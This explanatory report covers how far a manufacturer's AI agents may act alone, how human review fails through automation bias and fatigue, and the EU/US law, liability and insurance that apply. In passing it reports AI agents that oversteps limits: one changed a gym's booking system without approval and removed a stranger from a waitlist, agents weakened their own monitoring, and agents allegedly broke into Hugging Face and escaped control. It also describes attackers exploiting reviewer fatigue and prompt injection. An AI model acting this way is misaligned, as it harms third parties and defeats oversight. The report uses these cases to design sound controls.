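For the purchasing agent, the degree of autonomy depends mainly on when a buyer gets involved. The order for 200 seals at 2,400 euros could go four ways:

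| Degree | What the agent does | What the buyer does | Result if the buyer isn't paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends a supplier and a quantity | Places the order | The buyer copies a bad recommendation |
| Act after approval | Prepares the order and waits | Approves or rejects it | A wrong order goes out with the buyer's approval |
| Act within limits | Places the order, because it is below 10,000 euros | Decides only on larger orders | Wrong orders above the limit go out too |
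| Act and report | Places any order within its assignment | Reads a report afterwards | Nobody notices a wrong order until the invoice or the wrong part arrives |

An agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. The pump maker might let it order seals within limits but only advise on the choice of a new foundry. These degrees describe the formal arrangement, which may differ from what happens in practice. If a buyer approves every order without reading it, the agent is in effect acting alone, and the approval step still delays the orders.

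### Measuring how independently an agent works

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, therefore distinguish authority, meaning the decisions an agent is allowed to make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. They measure autonomy from a log of the agent's tasks:

$$IR = \frac{N_I}{N}, \qquad CR = \frac{N_C}{N}, \qquad AS = w_1\, IR + w_2\,(1 - CR)$$

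N is the number of tasks, N<sub>I</sub> the number the agent set itself while breaking down a larger goal, and N<sub>C</sub> the number on which it consulted someone. IR is the initiative rate, CR the consultation rate and AS the autonomy score. The firm chooses the weights, which add up to 1.

If the pump maker's agent carries out ten tasks on Monday, sets six of them itself and asks a buyer about two, its initiative rate is 0.6 and its consultation rate is 0.2. With equal weights, its autonomy score is 0.7.

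The score depends on how finely the agent divides its work. If it splits the same work into 20 tasks, sets itself 16 of them and still asks about two, the score rises to 0.85, although the agent has no more freedom than before. A question about a delivery address also counts as much as one about a 9,000-euro order. A firm would learn more from how often the agent asks about each kind of order, especially when that rate changes. If the agent used to ask about one casting order in five and now asks about one in twenty, someone should find out why.

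Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in a ten-week Beer Game. In each game, they gave one tier one of five instructions, ranging from "the user should drive all decisions" to "the user only observes", and kept the other tiers at the middle setting. They ran each combination twelve times, for a total of 240 games.

| Tier | Average cost | Change in cost when the score rises by 0.1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
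| Factory | 308 euros | −20 euros | 0.17 |
| Distributor | 211 euros | −21 euros | 0.03 |
| Wholesaler | 190 euros | +6 euros | 0.57 |
| Retailer | 157 euros | +7 euros | 0.02 |

The researchers conclude that autonomy helps firms far from the customer and hurts those close to the customer, which may need tighter human oversight. The experiment can't support that advice, because the simulated user approved every request. Human judgement therefore never improved an order, and its absence can't explain the retailer's extra costs. The pattern itself is also uncertain. Neither of the two results with low p-values would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four tiers, although a combined test did find a trend along the supply chain. The agents were also poor at the task, since the retailers met only 29% of demand on average when they were instructed to meet at least 95%.

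The scores averaged 0.83 and clustered near the top of the scale, even though some of the instructions told the agent to leave decisions to the user. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may not fully control autonomy. The pump maker should therefore set the degree of autonomy in its policy enforcement point rather than in the prompt.

### What should move an agent up or down?

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate repeated its advice to increase agents' autonomy in steps, but it gave no numbers. Utah, which lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, has set numbers for medicine.

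In one of its pilots, an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
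2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person.

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ABC News reports at least weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample of 10% in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

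A hundred clean cases are good evidence that the system has no common fault, because a fault that affected 5% of patients would have a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once. But by the 3/p rule, they exclude only harm rates above about 3%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 90% chance of getting through the first stage without an incident. Even 500 clean cases exclude only rates above about 0.6%.

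The 95% agreement target is looser still. If physicians disagreed with 5% of prescriptions in the second stage, about 25 of 500 patients would receive a treatment that a physician would have changed. That may be acceptable for mild acne, where the physician can correct the treatment a few days later. At the pump maker, the same rate would affect 2,500 of 50,000 orders a year, so the company should copy the stages but set stricter thresholds.

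Utah uses stricter thresholds elsewhere, in a pilot for refills of psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which are reviewed afterwards. The higher standard makes sense in the second stage because errors can then reach patients before the review.

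The state also corrected a weakness in an earlier refill pilot run by the company Doctronic. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pump maker should likewise count orders for seals and castings separately. The office also requires companies to treat handing a case to a person as correct behaviour, so that they don't benefit from an AI that asks for help too rarely.

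For the purchasing agent, the evidence for each promotion might look like this:

| Promotion | Evidence, for one category of parts |
|---|---|
| From advising to acting after approval | 300 recommendations that match what buyers chose before they saw them |
| From approval to acting within limits | 3,000 orders without a serious error, checked against deliveries and invoices, and tests of the spending limits |
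| From limits to acting and reporting | A longer record at the previous degree, a cap on total spending, and proof that buyers can cancel orders in time |

Moving the agent down should take much less evidence than moving it up, because an unnecessary demotion takes up a few days of buyers' time, while failing to demote the agent when needed could halt a production line. One severe error, a sign of an attack, or several failures on the nightly test orders should be enough, and the enforcement point can lower the limit automatically. The agent should also go back to needing approval when its model is replaced, until it passes the tests again.

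Human approval may itself be a weak safeguard. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every refill, but that reason holds only if the physicians catch the errors.

### Can buyers check 400 orders a day?

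A larger manufacturer's agents might prepare 400 orders a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 20 hours, which would fill the working day of two and a half buyers. A single buyer with an eight-hour day has 72 seconds per order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure. The ERP system doesn't show whether the buyer checked an order carefully before approving it.

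People miss errors even when they have time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the error in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

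They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone to repairs. A visible failure made them more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a buyer who has just caught a bad order may well be less careful by the third order after it.

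Participants readily noticed errors when an automatic check failed. This suggests that firms should use software to make hidden errors visible, such as a warning that the order is for 800 seals when the request was for 200. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, compared with 17% for beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An experienced buyer is therefore probably a better reviewer than an enthusiastic user of agents.

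Other studies also find that people overlook errors or defer to a machine, which psychologists call automation bias:

- At an X-ray research facility, the person working with a team of agents detected only 12% to 26% of the errors that some of the agents made, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). The agents often found faults through code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense.
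- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. An approval screen with one button for "approve" and a long form for "reject" would have the same effect.
- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Training may explain the difference, but cadets differ from the public in other ways too.

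Professional buyers may be better than volunteers at checking an agent's work. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the three other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of the bias. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, but a buyer with 300 orders to approve before going home has a similar reason to hurry.

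### When more review makes things worse

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness of their systems. Users get used to approval prompts and start accepting them without reading them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when a reviewer has too many actions to check. A program scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

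| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the percentages don't apply to real buyers. But the simulation shows that reviewing less can be safer if people tire quickly enough.

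An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. With a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval when the program sent 88% of routine actions for review. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest supplier could send dozens of trivial price corrections before a fraudulent one.

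### Everything, a sample or the riskiest orders?

The larger manufacturer has to choose which of its 400 daily orders to review. Assume that four of the orders are wrong, that a three-minute review catches 90% of errors, and that a 72-second review catches 40%. Assume also that simple rules flag 80 orders as risky, including three of the four wrong ones. The rules might flag new suppliers, unusual prices, large amounts and orders that are hard to cancel.

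| Method | Time per day | Wrong orders caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 400 for three minutes each | 20 hours | 3.6 |
| Review all 400 in one buyer's shift | 8 hours | 1.6 |
| Review a random 40 | 2 hours | 0.4 |
| Review the riskiest 80 | 4 hours | 2.7 |
| Review the riskiest 80 and a random 40 of the rest | 6 hours | 2.8 |

Reviewing by risk catches far more wrong orders per hour, but only if the rules for choosing which orders to review are good. If the rules were no better than chance, the 80 orders would contain 0.8 wrong ones on average, and the buyer would catch 0.7. The τ-bench results suggest that the agent's own confidence is a poor basis for these rules.

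Reviewing the additional 40 random orders catches almost no errors, but without it the firm would never learn what its rules miss. Random samples also help the firm notice when an agent has got worse. If a new fault affects 1% of orders, a random daily sample of 40 has a 33% chance of including an affected order on the first day and an 87% chance within five days. A sample can't be relied on to stop a single ruinous order, so the firm should review every order that could do serious damage.

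Buyers can also review a whole plan before the agent carries it out, an option the *Singapore Consensus* mentions. For example, a buyer could approve a plan to buy at most 600 seals this month from three named suppliers, and software could then check each order against it.

### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct testing like any other. A purchasing department can test its buyers' reviews by planting wrong orders in the approval queue and using software to block those orders from being sent. If a buyer catches 60 planted errors in a row, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that the buyer misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. Buyers who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so the department should test continuously and without notice.

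The results of tests with planted errors also affect whether a firm gives an agent more autonomy. If buyers approve 98% of an agent's orders unchanged, the agent may be very good or the buyers may have stopped reading, and the firm can't tell which without planting errors to see if the buyers catch them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skills to recognise mistakes. It also recommends that nobody review work they benefit from, so a production manager who urgently needs castings is the wrong person to approve the order for them.

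### Can the firm undo the action?

Good review matters most for actions that nobody can reverse. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system, without approval, so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites the case as an example of an agent achieving its goal through a shortcut its user never intended.

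The case comes from a single news report, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the harm fell on a stranger who had never agreed to deal with an agent and had no chance to approve anything. A purchasing agent could do similar damage by finding a way to claim a batch of castings that a foundry had reserved for someone else.

The pump maker can delete a draft order on its own, but it needs the supplier's consent to cancel one it has sent. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to another, the firm cannot undo the disclosure. No spending limit would stop that email, because sending it costs nothing. The firm therefore needs to classify the agent's tools by how reversible their effects are, as well as by how much money they can spend, and to require approval for tools whose effects are irreversible.

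The firm can sometimes make an action more reversible. If the ERP system holds each order for two hours before sending it, buyers have time to stop a mistake, and two hours hardly matter when delivery takes four weeks. Urgent orders could skip the wait but would need approval. The firm should also test its cancellation procedure with its main suppliers instead of relying on the agent's answer, which could be wrong, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

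### Keeping the monitoring out of the agent's reach

People need an accurate record of what an agent did to review, sample or reverse its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. An agent must therefore have no authority over its own monitoring, however much autonomy it has earned.

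At the pump maker, the agent's account should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. A separate program should choose which orders the buyers review, since an agent that chose them could leave out its mistakes, even unintentionally. Only named employees should be able to raise a limit, switch off an alert or restart an agent that someone has stopped. If a buyer asks the agent to "clear out old records to speed things up", it may delete its own drafts, but it won't be able to delete the log.

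## What do law, standards, liability and insurance require?

No AI law in the European Union or the United States requires the pump maker to keep a log that its purchasing agent can't delete, although keeping one is good practice. Most of the advice in official guidance is also voluntary. If the firm ignores it, the legal consequences come mainly after the agent has caused a loss. The test-bench agent is different because machinery has to meet binding safety requirements before anyone switches it on.

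### Duties before deployment in the EU

Suppose the pump maker is in the EU, where the AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. They must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the necessary technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

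The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applicants or acting as a safety component in a public water supply. They start on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products, such as lifts, that need an outside safety assessment.

Buying seals falls into neither group, so the purchasing agent isn't high-risk, however much it spends. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers who judge their own system not to be high-risk must still register it, but this applies only to systems with a listed use. Two lighter duties still apply. The firm using the agent must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and an agent that writes to a supplier's sales clerk must make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious.

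The test-bench agent is harder to classify. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's introduction, systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation have no safety function. An agent that sets the pump's speed fits that description, but its failure could still burst a pipe. If a separate pressure switch reliably prevents the burst, the pump maker has a good argument that the agent isn't a safety component. The European Commission's guidelines on such questions were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

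| EU law | Dates | In-house purchasing agent | Test-bench agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Not covered | Mostly replaced by the Machinery Regulation |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 | Not covered | Covered if the agent is part of the machine or substantially changes its safety |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Not covered unless the firm sells it | Covered if someone sells it as a product |
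| NIS2 Directive | In force through national laws | Covered at medium-sized and large firms | Covered at medium-sized and large firms |

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027, the corrected starting date given by the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. The regulation already includes some rules on machine learning. For example, a machine that can change its own behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments make the regulation the main framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

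The pump maker could take on a manufacturer's duties just by connecting an agent to a bench it already owns. The regulation treats a firm as the manufacturer if it modifies a machine in a way that adds to the danger and forces changes to the existing safety controls. The pump maker would probably be treated as the manufacturer if the agent doubled how often the bench reached a dangerous pressure and the firm had to redesign the shutdown system to compensate.

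The Commission must add the AI Act's main technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the provisions the Commission has to carry over, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26, which obliges firms that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. A factory that runs a machine with high-risk AI will therefore have to find its own duties in workplace safety law.

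High-risk systems of a type already on the market before the new dates also get a grace period, which ends for the provider when the design changes significantly. It may not last long for an agent that gets a new model twice a year, although the regulation doesn't settle whether a new model is a significant change.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must design these products securely, fix vulnerabilities during a support period, and warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting one. The act would cover a pump sold with a built-in maintenance agent, but not an agent the pump maker builds for its own purchasing department. High-risk AI that meets the act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration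 covers them.

The NIS2 Directive hardly mentions AI, but it may be the most important security law for the purchasing agent. It requires medium-sized and large companies in many sectors, including machinery manufacturing, to manage cyber risks through proportionate measures such as access control and checks on their software suppliers. A firm that gave an agent unlimited access to its payment system would have trouble defending that as proportionate. But the directive sets no threshold that an agent must meet, and nobody has to approve the agent before it is deployed.

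### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that makes a manufacturer test an AI agent before using it, but some older safety rules apply. For example, federal workplace rules require a plant with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to follow a written procedure for reviewing changes to its technology before making them. Connecting an agent to a reactor's controls would almost certainly be such a change.

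Most work specifically on agents comes from NIST, which writes standards and guidance but can't fine anyone for ignoring them. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. Its cybersecurity centre then planned to examine how firms identify agents and decide what those agents may do (*NCCoE Targets Agentic AI Risks in 2026 Cybersecurity Roadmap*, CDO Magazine, 2026). By October, NIST had published design principles for managing agents' identities in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A manufacturer can use these principles to design accounts for its agents, but it can't certify an agent against them.

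Guidance on what to do after a failure is more developed. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

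They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or controls. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of physical equipment, so both of the pump maker's agents could cause one. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because the attacker instructed them. If the purchasing agent sends an order to an unapproved supplier, the firm's buyers may not know for days whether prompt injection caused it. The firm therefore needs a response that works in either case.

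Several of the practices would suit the pump maker:

- Give the agent access only to the networks on a strict list, through a gateway that the firm monitors.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigured systems.
- Build a way to stop an agent quickly, and hold drills.
- Record near-misses as well as incidents.
- Check that the containment works before restarting the agent.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends that operators coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But because these practices are voluntary, they give a supplier harmed by the pump maker's agent no right to be told about the incident.

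The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are also still unsettled. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying them as future work. NIST's *AI Incident Response* describes plans for separate work on attacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction.

### How advice becomes binding

A contract can make voluntary guidance mandatory. The US Defense Department's contracts require suppliers that hold certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication and to pass that requirement on to their subcontractors. If the pump maker makes parts for a naval shipyard and its agent reads the protected drawings, the contract requires the firm to follow NIST's advice. A private customer could likewise require its suppliers to follow the Five Eyes guidance, which CISA (2026) and its partners issued as recommendations.

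Negligence claims are a less certain route. A court asks whether the firm took reasonable care, and published guidance is evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Following common practice isn't always enough. In a 1932 American case, a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner responsible.

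Following the guidance can also help a defendant. Ohio, for example, gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Negligence law is more useful to an injured technician than to a supplier that lost money, because American courts often reject negligence claims between businesses for purely financial losses and leave the parties to their contract. For most purchasing errors, the contract therefore matters more than the guidance.

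### Who pays for a wrong order?

If the pump maker's agent orders 800 seals instead of 200, the firm probably owes the supplier 9,600 euros. Software isn't a legal person, so the law generally treats its actions as those of the firm that uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted a rule that programs can form a contract even if nobody at either firm reviewed their actions. The firm's internal spending limit is no defence if the supplier didn't know about it.

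A firm may escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but this rule is hard to apply when both sides use software. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. Nobody had been watching the trades, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and in 2020 it ruled against Quoine.

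That test works for a fixed program because its author can say what it was meant to do in each situation. The developer of a language model can't say what the model was meant to do with a particular order for seals. A United Nations model law on automated contracts, adopted in 2024, has an optional rule that fits agents better. Under that rule, a supplier couldn't rely on an order that the customer had no reason to expect if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. The rule would probably apply to an order for 80,000 seals, but an order for 800 might just reflect a busy month. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

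A firm can also be liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused his refund request.

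Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the information its chatbot gave a passenger. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

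The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a consumer and a chatbot that couldn't change any records. It is still a warning for the pump maker. If its agent promises a customer by email that a pump can handle acid, the firm is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent.

The firm might try to recover its losses from the agent's vendor, but standard business software terms often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost production. If the pump maker pays 30,000 euros a year for the agent, and the agent orders the wrong seals and stops the assembly line at a cost of 100,000 euros, the firm could recover at most 30,000 euros and quite possibly nothing. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small manufacturer usually has to accept the terms or find another vendor.

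The pump maker has more room to negotiate with its own suppliers. It could agree with the seal supplier that orders above 10,000 euros bind neither side until a named buyer confirms them, and that the pump maker may cancel any order within two hours. The supplier may ask for something in return, such as a fee for cancelled orders.

Different rules apply to physical injuries. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a contract can't exclude this liability. The directive doesn't let a business recover its own losses, so it would cover a customer's employee hurt by a defective pump controller but not the cost of a stopped assembly line.

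### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents in which the company's agents acted outside their tests. In the most serious one, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and deceived the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told it they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then withheld the details.

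No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants an order to stop the practices, repayment of victims' losses, and $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and an order that restricted testing could cost the company far more.

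The case is about a developer's experiments, so it would not directly settle what a manufacturer owes its suppliers. But the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments, and a victim could make a similar argument against a factory whose agent broke into a supplier's system. The deception allegation is relevant to any firm that advertises its agents as secure, because a false claim about safeguards can be unlawful even where the safeguards are voluntary.

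### What certificates and audits test

A certificate may cover a firm's procedures, a product as its vendor sells it, or the agent as the firm has installed it. Buyers can easily confuse these three types of certificate.

| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Does it test the installed agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | The organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | No |
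| SOC 2 report on a service provider | Controls such as access rights, in some reports over several months | It tests the provider's controls, not the agent's decisions |
| IEC 62443 certificate for an industrial component | The security features of one product | No, because the customer's settings may differ |
| Conformity assessment under the Machinery Regulation | The machine's design and protective functions | Yes, for the safety of the machine as assessed |
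| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | The vendor's safeguards, including outside technical tests of the agent | Partly, because the customer may add other tools |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a firm manages AI risks in an organised way. This helps, because a firm where nobody is responsible for the price list will probably keep making the same mistakes. But an auditor can confirm that the firm has a procedure for testing spending limits without testing whether a 10,000-euro limit blocks an order for 10,001 euros.

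AIUC-1 is closer to what the pump maker needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced it in 2025 and also arranges insurance for agents. The company therefore has reason to want realistic tests, but also to want many customers to pass. Even a good test of the vendor's agent can't cover the pump maker's own supplier list and ERP limits.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators. The pump maker could hire an auditor to attack a copy of its whole system with an order just over the limit, three orders of 8,000 euros for the same machine, and a quote with a planted instruction. The auditor's report should name the versions of the model, prompt and tools, because the results may no longer apply once any of them changes.

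### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay for a loss that a firm couldn't otherwise survive, but ordinary policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. General liability insurance mostly covers injury and damage to other people's property, so it wouldn't pay for 600 surplus seals that an agent ordered by mistake. Some crime policies cover fraud only if someone deceives an employee, so it is unclear whether they would pay if someone deceived an agent.

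Exclusions are also becoming more explicit. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which would apply to any claim arising from the use of AI. A manufacturer should therefore read its renewal documents before connecting an agent, because the new policy may add an AI exclusion.

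Insurers have good reason to worry, because copies of the same model can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing 1 million euros. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying 1 billion euros. The average cost is 10 million euros a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a loss of 1 billion.

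Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy from Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI tool performs worse than expected. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, for example, could lead to a payment. Somebody has to measure how well the tool works before such a policy can be sold, which is more than most certificates require. The policy doesn't cover the expected rate of errors, so if the pump maker's agent was expected to get 5% of its orders wrong and did, the firm would have no claim.

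### Do binding rules speed adoption or delay it?

The AI Act is meant both to protect people and to promote the adoption of trustworthy AI. Its supporters argue that firms will buy AI more readily if they know it has met a common standard. Critics reply that compliance is expensive and slow, especially for small firms, and that some useful systems will never reach the market.

The EU's experience so far supports the critics. In 2026 the EU admitted that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected, and that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly. This is evidence against imposing duties before anyone has explained how to meet them, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the standards had been ready.

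Research on earlier rules suggests that regulation can hold back new products, but that clear guidelines can reduce delays. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit, and that launches of new apps then fell by half. That is a large effect, though some of the apps that left may have had little value. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that in the United States, the first medical device of a new kind took 34% longer to get approval than later ones. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the regulator published objective guidelines.

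Clear rules may therefore cost much less than equally strict but vague ones. Neither study is about industrial agents, and there is little direct evidence that binding AI rules have made manufacturers more willing to buy such agents. When Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked builders of agents about their priorities, far more put technical performance first than compliance, so the law may not be the main obstacle for many firms.

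The argument from trust is most convincing where a firm can't test an agent itself. The pump maker can test its own purchasing agent on 3,000 old orders, but it can't test the agent its foundry uses to accept orders and promise delivery dates. A binding minimum standard for such agents would give the pump maker some assurance about a system it has no right to inspect.
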